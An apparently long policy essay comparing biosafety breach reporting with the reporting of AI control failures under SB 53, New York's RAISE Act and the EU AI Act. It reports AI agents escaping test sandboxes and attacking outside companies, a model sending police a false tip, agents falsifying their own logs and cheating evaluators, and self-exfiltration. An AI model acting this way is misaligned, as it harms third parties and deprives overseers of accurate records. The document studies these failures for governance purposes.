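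The argument against calling this a breach by the AI system is that the model acted on what it had been told. In one of the four cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task. Bouke reports that the command for doing so didn't work because of another configuration error, and that the model tried seven more times.

It was still a breach, because the outside organisations had not consented and their systems were just as exposed whoever was at fault. Similarly, the three laboratory workers who caught tularaemia at level 2 were infected because somebody had misidentified the strain, but containment had still failed. A spill in a cabinet with a badly fitted filter is also a release if the pathogen gets out, even though the technician did nothing wrong. The record should list the operator's error as a cause, rather than omit the event because of it.

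Preventing the next error still requires distinguishing between kinds of error. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on how the incidents differed. He points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were accidentally connected to the internet, and AISI allowed access on purpose. In Martin's view, the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

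An open connection that no agent uses is a containment failure worth fixing, like a hole in a glove, but it should not count as a breach by an AI system. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents. If every run with a possible connection counted as a breach, one configuration error could produce thousands of breaches, and the few that reached somebody would be hard to find.

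Scope is harder to judge when instructions leave something out. Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but according to Bot Mutiny the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The false tip is better treated as out of scope, even though a strict reading could allow it, because an operator can authorise only what it has the right to do itself. Anthropic had no right to send the police invented evidence, so not mentioning forms could not have given the model permission to do it.

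### An action that a user asked for

The same principle applies to users. If a customer tells an agent to delete the customer's own photographs and regrets it the next day, there is damage but no breach. If an employee asks an agent for a colleague's salary and the agent enters the payroll database to find it, that is a breach, because the employee had no authority to grant access. The employee may also have misused the agent, so breach and misuse can overlap.

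A researcher who opens a tube inside a cabinet to start an experiment has not spilled anything, even though the pathogen is out of its tube. But the researcher can't permit a colleague to carry the open tube down the corridor, because the laboratory's rules apply to both of them.

Asking for a result also does not mean approving every way of getting it. When AISI asked its agents to find a piece of data in a simulated network, it did not authorise them to deceive a stranger. An agent's operator should therefore check whether the user requested the particular action, and then whether the user had the authority to request it.

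### An attempt that a control blocked

If an AI agent tries to open a forbidden folder and is blocked, the event should count as a near miss, not a breach. It is the closest match to a spill inside a biosafety cabinet, because something went wrong but the primary barrier held.

Developers should still count blocked attempts, which can be much more common than successful ones. In one evaluation Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so a record of breaches alone would show only those three runs.

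In another set of cyber tests, AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. One attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI said the attempt could have succeeded if the institute's systems had been less secure. If every such attempt counted as a breach, the term would cover routine events in testing, and reports of agents reaching real people would be harder to pick out.

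If an agent leaves its sandbox but the company's wider network controls stop it, that should still count as a breach, because the agent has acted somewhere it had no permission to be. The select agent program decided the opposite about the centrifuge cup that leaked inside a cabinet. NIH's draft, which covers such failures at biosafety levels 3 and 4, is the better model for AI because developers may have few other ways to discover that a sandbox is weak before an agent gets through every layer of control.

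An attempt counts as blocked only if a control that the operator put in place stops it before it reaches anyone else. The attempt to add malicious code to the software project failed, but it was not blocked, because the maintainer had to deal with real accounts set up under fake identities.

### Deceiving overseers without any outside effect

An agent working entirely inside its sandbox might change a log to hide a mistake. No data leaves and no third party is involved, so an effects test would miss the change unless the log was off limits. The definition includes such tampering separately because oversight is part of containment.

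If a technician switches off a cabinet's airflow alarm before starting work, the laboratory can no longer tell whether the cabinet is working. Even if nothing spills and the air flows properly all day, a later statement that nothing escaped is much less reliable. An ordinary spill in the same cabinet would be less serious, because staff could see it and clean it up.

Deception also corrupts the records that people use to find every other kind of breach. Bouke notes that concealment leads to under-recording of both blocked and successful attempts. A developer whose agents hide their mistakes could therefore have a better record than one whose agents keep accurate logs.

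It is hard to decide when an inaccurate statement amounts to deception, because a language model's wrong summary of a day's work is usually just an error. Investigators can avoid some arguments about motive by asking whether the overseers lost a means of oversight. They have lost one if an agent deletes or falsifies a record that its monitors rely on, or disguises an action so that they don't review it. A poor argument in reasoning that monitors can read doesn't have this effect, so the invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found are not breaches in themselves, although the researchers warn that such reasoning could make monitoring more difficult.

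Some definitions of loss of control set a much higher threshold. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses the term for a state in which people can't reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made by AI inside a company in time to prevent serious harm. One falsified log falls far short of that. But auditing is one of those four abilities, and a company that ignored falsified logs until it could no longer audit the AI's changes might have no reliable record of when it lost that ability.

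## Which AI control failures must be reported and how they are graded

No law in the United States or the European Union clearly requires developers to report most of the AI control failures described so far. Laboratory rules mostly require a report after a breach, whereas AI rules mostly require one only after death, injury or serious damage. The main exception is a California provision about models that deceive their developers.

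### What California counts as critical

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in 2026. It applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These "frontier developers" must report any "critical safety incident" involving such a model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

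- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

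The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, isn't a critical safety incident unless it leads to death or injury. A laboratory, however, would have to report a stolen vial of anthrax bacteria immediately, even if it soon got the vial back.

The second kind has the highest threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An unsupervised cyberattack that cost a hospital chain $900 million and injured nobody would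 probably not qualify.

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but the injury requirement excludes most cases. If a developer couldn't switch off an agent for a week and nobody got hurt, the incident would not count under the third heading.

The legislature deliberately chose this emphasis on harm. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes lawmakers had made to satisfy opponents. One narrowed certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm", and another cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

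### When a model deceives its developer

The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, so it is California's closest equivalent to a laboratory rule. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and found that this was the only trigger that currently works without confirmed harm.

It applies only when a model deceives its own developer, which makes it narrower than it first appears. An agent that a business runs on its own computers could falsify the business's logs without affecting the developer's monitoring. Similarly, when Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity during the UK security test, which a government institute ran, it misled strangers and got around controls that were not Anthropic's.

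The exemption for tests is sensible and fairly narrow. A developer doesn't have to report that a model falsified a log in a test designed to find out whether it would. The exemption doesn't apply if the model falsifies a log during an ordinary coding test, because that test wasn't designed to elicit deception.

The risk threshold is harder to apply. An agent might alter a log to hide failed code, which is plainly deceptive, but its developer could reasonably doubt that the alteration made a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths more likely. Another developer might think that any model that falsifies logs is more dangerous than it had assumed. SB 53 gives no method for choosing between these views. The developer makes the first judgement about its own product, as the University of Wisconsin did with its loose air hose.

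The provision covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, which can include an attempt that the controls defeat. A developer might have to report a blocked attempt that involved deception, but not a case where an agent openly broke into another company's computers and did limited damage. Reporting meant to show how well containment works would have nearly the opposite priorities.

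### Fifteen days, and then silence

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Both periods begin when the company discovers the incident, and SB 53 sets no deadline for discovery. A company with poor monitoring can therefore comply with the law while reporting an incident long after it happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

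The report can be very short. The state's reporting mechanism must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. On Form 3, a laboratory reports how far the pathogen got and how many people it may have reached, but California requires no equivalent. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to.

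Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could include a harmless breach, but only if the developer considered it relevant.

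The public can't obtain the incident reports under California's public records law. Cal OES may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information. Few companies train models this large, so their incidents will be hard to anonymise, just as laboratory accidents are when only eight organisations in the country run level 4 laboratories.

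Because of this confidentiality, outsiders can't tell whether any developer has filed a report. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### The break-in that did not qualify

The hearing was about the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI explained it on 21 July.

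In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the event against SB 53 that month. Nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception provision could apply. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to finish their task. The public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exemption for tests probably didn't help OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the risk threshold would be the hardest requirement to meet.

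Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident, which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes the case for deception much stronger than it was in July. It is also reasonable to argue that the incident met the risk threshold, because it was an unsupervised cyberattack, which the legislature listed among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

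The order of events illustrates a problem that Arnold and Llerena had already identified. A developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, but establishing them may take the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to start. Arnold and Llerena would prefer a trigger based on how much officials could learn, covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that expose failures of safety and security. People would also dispute what counts as unexpected, but a developer usually knows straight away that something surprised it, whereas it may need weeks to decide whether a model was being deceptive.

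OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's office published recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

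### New York copies California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally tied reportable incidents to critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The legislature amended the act in 2026, and Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena say Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

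New York has a shorter reporting deadline than California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the deadline under the RAISE Act as 72 hours. But a shorter deadline doesn't make more events reportable, so an intrusion too minor to report in California would presumably be too minor in New York as well.

The shared definition lets developers apply one test to an event instead of three, but any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two states. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, acknowledges that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

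### Europe's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
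- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition leaves out near misses, but the third result could still cover some events that seem harmless. For example, the agent that looked around a payroll database and left might have infringed rules meant to protect personal data.

Gomez and colleagues doubt that a developer could apply this part of the definition in practice. The developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what counts as infringing each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in its records. The payroll example is easy only because it concerns one familiar area of law.

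Under Article 73 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for any other reportable incident.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to fulfil it. The code adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories have five days to report. This category includes the theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", an AI control failure in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

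If a model copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing, California would not require a report unless the model had also deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. A developer that had signed the European code would probably have to report within five days, since the code names self-exfiltration specifically. The code helps companies comply with an Act whose definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so the developer might argue that an idle copy had led to none of the listed results, but that argument would be weak.

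These reports go to the European AI Office and are mostly confidential. In July, Arnold and Llerena expected enforcement to begin soon. They point out that the Act lets the EU share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials could learn about an American company's breach from the EU even if they had no right to be told about it under American law.

### The OECD's hazards

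The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, calls the events that these laws leave out AI hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, which the OECD defines as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The harm doesn't have to be serious. In a laboratory, a centrifuge leak by itself would be a hazard, and an infection from the leak would be an incident.

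The OECD's terms don't require anyone to report. Its AI Incidents Monitor finds cases by searching the news, so it will miss hazards known only to a developer's engineers. The separate, public AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes "near harm" events, but outsiders can't submit events that a developer has kept to itself. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

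### Two harmless events under every rule

The table applies the rules to the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, and to a hypothetical agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails. The last two rows give the results for the closest laboratory events, an exposure that infects nobody and a leak that stays inside a safety cabinet.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | False police tip | Blocked attempt to leave a sandbox |
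|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No report | Report only if the model deceived its developer, outside a test for deception, and showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No report | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | In force, applying in stages | Probably no report, as no listed harm followed | No report |
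| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Probably no report | No report, as nothing got out |
| OECD definitions | No duty to report | Hazard, if it could plausibly have led to harm | Hazard, on the same condition |
| Select agent rule | In force | Immediate report of the exposure | No report if nobody was exposed |
| NIH draft, levels 3 and 4 | Proposed | Report of the exposure | Report of the leak |

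The tip is the clearer mismatch. It reached a real police department, so it resembles an exposure, which a laboratory would have to report. The AI rules require no report because a spam filter caught the message. SB 53 might not have applied anyway, since Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may have been trained with less computing power than the law's threshold.

Suppose instead that detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent man. The arrest would probably be an incident under the OECD's definition, and in Europe it might count as an infringement of his rights. In California, Anthropic would still not have to report it unless somebody was injured, and even then it could dispute whether filling in a form was a "loss of control".

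A laboratory that handles plague does not currently have to report a leak that a second barrier catches, so the AI rules are not unusually lax when they exempt blocked attempts from reporting.

### Deadlines and danger levels

The different European deadlines seem to reflect urgency. They can't be a severity scale, because a company gets two days to report a failed power grid and ten to report a death. A grid failure can spread while officials wait, whereas the facts of a death are unlikely to change in a week. Nearly all harmless events have no deadline because they aren't reportable. Self-exfiltration is the main exception, and its deadline falls between those for a grid failure and a death.

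The levels that AI developers publish mostly describe what a model can do. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model had reached a critical threshold for its ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some internal work with it. A model can reach this level without harming anyone. The level also can't be used to compare two breaches by the same model, just as knowing that a laboratory works with Ebola doesn't help determine which of two torn gloves there was the more serious breach.

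Developers grade events privately. Sidhu and colleagues describe monitoring systems that assign a severity to each alert so that it reaches the right people. But the industry has no standard classification, so one company's "high" may be another's "moderate". The box on Form 3 has the same weakness, although laboratories send their answers to the government.

It is also hard to find out who inside an AI company decides that an event is reportable. Carlucci and colleagues searched developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws for the person or team in charge of each safety task, and found nobody named for incident reporting. They accept that companies may have given someone the job without announcing it. In a registered laboratory, the responsible official has that job.

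### Scales for losing control

Apollo Research, a group that tests advanced models for deception, proposed a graded scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The scale separates "deviation", "bounded loss of control" and "strict loss of control" by how severe the consequences are and how long they last. Carlucci and colleagues contrast this approach with definitions that reserve "loss of control" for a permanent loss of oversight.

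A harmless breach would presumably be a deviation, the lowest of the three grades. Persistence could help separate some cases within that grade. An agent that acted outside its scope for three days before anyone noticed seems worse than one that staff stopped after a minute, even if neither did any damage. But the three grades are meant to cover everything up to a permanent global disaster, so they do little to distinguish an agent that opened the wrong folder from one that falsified its logs.

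Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer a different sequence, based on how close an event came to harm. A hazard is a dangerous condition in the system, and a situation arises once that condition is exposed to the outside world. An event that follows is a near miss if it could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event if it did.

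Anthropic's misconfigured security tests can illustrate the sequence. The configuration error was a hazard, and it became a situation once the test environment had a live internet connection. An agent entering another organisation's system and leaving without damaging anything would have been a near miss, while deleting the organisation's data would have been a harm event.

This scheme can classify harmless events, and it ranks an unused connection below an intrusion, as a containment scale should. But its "near miss" category is too broad. It would include both an agent that a firewall stopped at once and one that spent a day inside a third party's network, provided neither did any damage. Anyone using the scheme to judge containment would need to record separately how many barriers the agent crossed.

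Any scale also requires agreement on what counts as one event. Officials could reasonably record the UK test's 19 unauthorised actions, spread over 10 runs, as one incident, ten or nineteen. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsettled question. The answer affects severity as well as the total, because nineteen minor incidents look less alarming than one large incident made up of the same actions.

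### When other countries should hear

Gomez and colleagues propose a test for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Like the WHO's Annex 2, it is a series of questions, but it has three possible results. Officials escalate incidents that need coordination between countries, send alerts about those that others should know of, and discard the rest.

Three kinds of event are escalated immediately, even if nobody has been harmed: help with making weapons of mass destruction, the copying of a model's weights out of the developer's systems, and the developer's loss of control over a model. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report. They argue for escalating before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and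 its consequences. Weight theft fits these conditions well because the developer knows about the theft but not what the thief is doing with the copy, and the eventual victims know nothing until it is too late.

For other events, officials consider how severe the harm was and whether it crossed borders. They also assess incidents together if they share a root cause and happened close enough in time, which would help with the UK test's nineteen actions. EU rules for banks and other financial firms already require this grouping for computer failures. Finally, if a narrowly avoided incident revealed a weakness that could affect other systems or countries, officials send an alert.

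The method can therefore rank an event that harmed nobody. A blocked sandbox escape would lead to an alert if other developers used the same software and had the same weakness, but officials would discard it if the flaw existed only in one company's settings. The police tip might also lead to an alert, since Anthropic found other cases of its models submitting forms on real websites. As in California, it is unclear whether filling in a form counts as a loss of control.

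Gomez and colleagues tried the method on ten cases, most of them real. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. One alert concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The exposure had done modest damage but could have done severe damage if somebody had exploited it. The method classed an alleged ricin plot as "discard", although it could have killed people. "Discard" means only that other countries don't need to respond, so a regulator would be wrong to use the same test to decide which events are trivial at home.

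Their most useful idea for AI control failures comes from their discussion of the psychological harm that chatbots may do to a small share of a very large number of users. Such harm is always occurring, so a rule that required a report whenever it occurred would apply permanently. They suggest that companies instead report an abnormal change in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Blocked attempts to break out of a sandbox are also too common in some tests to report one by one, but if a new model made ten times as many attempts as the last one, that would be worth knowing even if every attempt failed.

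### What companies disclose by choice

Most of what the public knows about AI control failures comes from companies and institutes that had no clear legal duty to disclose them. OpenAI voluntarily explained its part in the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

Voluntary disclosure can produce far more detail than California's four required items, but the company chooses what to disclose and when. Mission Local describes another incident, from May, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of it only in September, from Reuters. Companies can also benefit from staying quiet because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, those that volunteer information attract more scrutiny.

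Outside investigators help, but OpenAI limited the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of whether the company should have stopped them sooner. California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation, which should not depend on OpenAI's permission in the same way.

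### Assessors inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made longer-lasting arrangements with outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

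OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They each work within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor with this kind of access could find a harmless breach that no law requires the developer to report, much as an inspector who reads a laboratory's medical records can find an exposure that was never reported to the government. Redacting details that would help an attacker is reasonable. A delay is more worrying if other developers use the same faulty software, because they can't fix a weakness they don't know about.

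The comparison with bank examiners is too generous in one respect, because a bank can't send its examiners away, while SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to have outside auditors. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes a law, signed in September, that sets up a way to certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. The governor's November recommendations would go further and make independent testing compulsory throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

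## Where the comparison between laboratories and AI holds and where it fails

A duty that works for handling plague bacteria may not work for software, so the difference between laboratory rules and AI rules is not in itself a reason to change the AI rules. Several researchers have proposed borrowing different things from laboratories or other dangerous industries.

### What others would borrow

Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) examined the Federal Select Agent Program in *Catching bugs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They think the program is a good precedent for requiring a licence to develop the riskiest AI models, not just to sell them. They also think government inspectors could do the job if they had continuing training and outside advice. The rules would combine checklists for known dangers with case-by-case judgement for uncertain ones.

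Between 2003 and 2016, the program suspended or revoked ten registrations; about 300 organisations were registered in 2016. From 2014 to 2021, it received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty needed it, and the program refused eight. These refusals are evidence that the program restrains laboratories, but they don't show how many accidents it prevented. The study's summary doesn't include breach reporting among its lessons for AI, so the study supports the system around the reports more than the reports themselves.

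*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a duty to report. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, which the developer would have to report. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur attack the power grid, and then found a customer using it to plan such an attack, the developer would have to report this even if the attack never took place.

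The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovery. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega justifies these powers by comparison with nuclear power, aviation and laboratories. In 2024, for instance, an American nuclear plant had to report that its secondary containment had been inoperable for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

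Ortega acknowledges that this plan rewards developers for claiming less, because they then have less to report. An agency could counter this incentive by reviewing each case before release and insisting on some broad claims. A larger gap is that the plan covers only models already released to the public. Only one of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit happened during ordinary customer use, so the plan might miss most AI control failures, depending on how it treated tests of released models.

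Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on health care, transport and cybersecurity instead of laboratories. Writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they proposed combining compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports of incidents that the law doesn't cover, and reports from the public and journalists. An independent board would investigate significant incidents.

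The best evidence cited for compulsory reporting comes from hospitals. New York's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system covered only the most serious cases, which probably explains part of the gap, but it is still too large to dismiss.

Dixon and Frase described an AI incident as an event that causes harm, so their 2024 plan would not by itself cover harmless breaches. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase also counted near misses in a 2025 report.

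GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes building directly on select agent reporting with a central register of accidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI. The register would include a virus spill in an automated laboratory, but not AI control failures outside biology, such as an AI agent breaking into a payroll database.

### Two objections to the whole comparison

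*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences matter more than the similarities, though it accepts that similar methods may still be useful in both fields. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which doctors understand increasingly well, while AI could do damage through computers, infrastructure, courts or governments. Laboratories also know what to report and to whom, whereas AI developers had no clear standards and nobody to report to. California and the EU have since partly filled that gap.

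The variety of possible damage is a serious problem for rules like California's, which have to list the harms that count. It matters less for a rule based on limits, because an official can know that an agent had no permission to enter a hospital's network without foreseeing what it might do there.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to treating these events mainly as a loss of control over AI. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do when they attacked Hugging Face, and that the failure was in the company's security and oversight. They would rather hold companies liable than treat the model as a technical mystery.

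A report about an AI agent's motives could distract from the decisions of the people who ran it. A reporting rule could avoid much of this problem by requiring reports to identify who set the agent's permissions and who was monitoring it. Liability is a poor substitute for breach reporting, because courts usually require a loss, which a harmless breach may not cause. Victims also can't sue over an intrusion they never hear about.

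### The argument from precedent

The case for copying the laboratory rule depends on seven conditions that make the rule useful in laboratories:

1. Someone sets the limit in advance.
2. Somebody can notice when the hazard crosses it.
3. People know how dangerous the hazard is.
4. Early notice helps to prevent harm.
5. Breaches are separate events.
6. Officials can handle the number of reports.
7. Outsiders can check what the laboratory tells them.

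If AI meets these conditions well enough, governments have a reason to require AI developers to report harmless breaches too. Laboratories don't meet them perfectly either. Nobody at the Lanzhou factory noticed its leak for weeks, and Texas A&M kept an infection from its regulator for about a year. To judge the comparison fairly, we need to ask whether AI falls much further short than laboratories do, and whether a change to the rule could make up the difference.

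### 1. Someone sets the limit in advance

A safety cabinet has walls, so a spill is either inside or outside. An AI agent's limits are partly written in ordinary language, and the people who wrote them may not have anticipated everything the agent could do, so it can be less clear whether the agent has exceeded them. For nine of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, the reports don't make clear whether the agent could have finished its task without exceeding its limits.

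Unlike a laboratory wall, the limit on an agent can also disappear while the agent is working. On long tasks, an agent's software may condense the earlier record to save space, and the condensed version may leave out a restriction. Bouke cites experiments from *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) in which agents went out of control in 87% of runs when a restriction was lost this way.

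In the same experiments, agents in ten high-risk fields crossed the limit in 62% of runs when the restrictions had degraded. Once the researchers restored the original restriction, the agents never crossed it, although the forbidden action was still available. A clear limit may therefore prevent some breaches, as well as making the rest easier to identify.

Some software limits are also more exact than any laboratory barrier. People can disagree about which barrier was primary when a centrifuge leaks, but a list of permitted folders leaves no room for that kind of dispute. This condition therefore holds for technical permissions but often fails for written instructions. Developers could make it hold more often by recording an agent's scope before the task begins and keeping the record where the agent can't change it.

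### 2. Somebody can notice the crossing

Pathogens don't try to hide, and a cabinet filter that leaks in use will probably also leak during an inspection. An AI model, however, may behave differently when it recognises a test, or conceal what it has done. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that agents at OpenAI cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a filter.

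An agent's account of its work may not help investigators much. Tucker and colleagues warn against reading intentions into a model's written reasoning, because the text reflects only what is plausible given the model's training data and context. Whether or not investigators accept that view, a record of what an agent did is better evidence than its explanation.

Complete logs give developers an advantage over laboratories, but someone still has to read the logs. Bouke reports that an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, that the company detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and that the disclosure came on 24 September.

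AI developers are worse placed than laboratories when a system conceals its actions, but may be better placed otherwise. The laboratory rule on reporting losses would partly help with concealment. A laboratory reports a missing vial before it knows where the vial went, and a developer could likewise report a deleted or altered log before it knows what the agent was doing.

### 3. People know how dangerous the hazard is

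As Anthropic found with its safety levels, a developer usually knows much less about a new model than a microbiologist knows about a pathogen. Wei and Heim point out that abilities can emerge unexpectedly after release and create unforeseen kinds of incident. If an agent can't make use of a stolen password this spring, its successor might be able to by autumn.

However, the laboratory rules also deal poorly with new hazards. Anderson-Samways and Acharya criticise the select agent program for regulating a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous, which leaves out new ones that scientists might engineer. Experts disagree about how dangerous a pathogen would be if nobody has made it yet. The program has also tended to react to events, as when its powers expanded after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

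A former CDC official gave two reasons why the program had not moved towards case-by-case judgement. Inspectors doubted they had the expertise, and officials feared liability if an inspector misjudged a risk. With a checklist, they could blame the laboratory for not following it. This was one person's impression, but an AI regulator could easily face the same pressures.

Canada may be a better model. Research laboratories there need a licence to work with human pathogens and must plan for the risks of their own experiments, including those that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Canada also keeps a list of pathogens subject to stricter rules, but these account for only 0.2% of regulated work.

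A list of dangerous AI models would go out of date quickly, so this part of the American system does not carry over. This weakens the case for reporting less than it seems to, because reports are one way to find out what a new model will do. But without a list, incidents are harder to grade. Officials can say that an AI agent crossed two barriers, but they may have no good basis for saying how close it came to causing a disaster.

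### 4. Early notice helps to prevent harm

A worker who inhales *Brucella* may not have symptoms for weeks, which gives a doctor time to start preventive treatment. But an AI agent can copy a customer database or send a thousand messages before anybody reads the first alert, so even a report within an hour would often be too late to prevent the immediate effect.

After the event, though, developers have options that doctors lack. They can undo some of an agent's actions, whereas nobody can undo an infection. The AI company that Carlucci and colleagues describe could also fix its security or monitoring, change how it trains its models, pass the case to its researchers or tell the public. A developer can stop or restrict every copy of a model at once if customers use it through the developer's own computers, but not if people have downloaded the weights.

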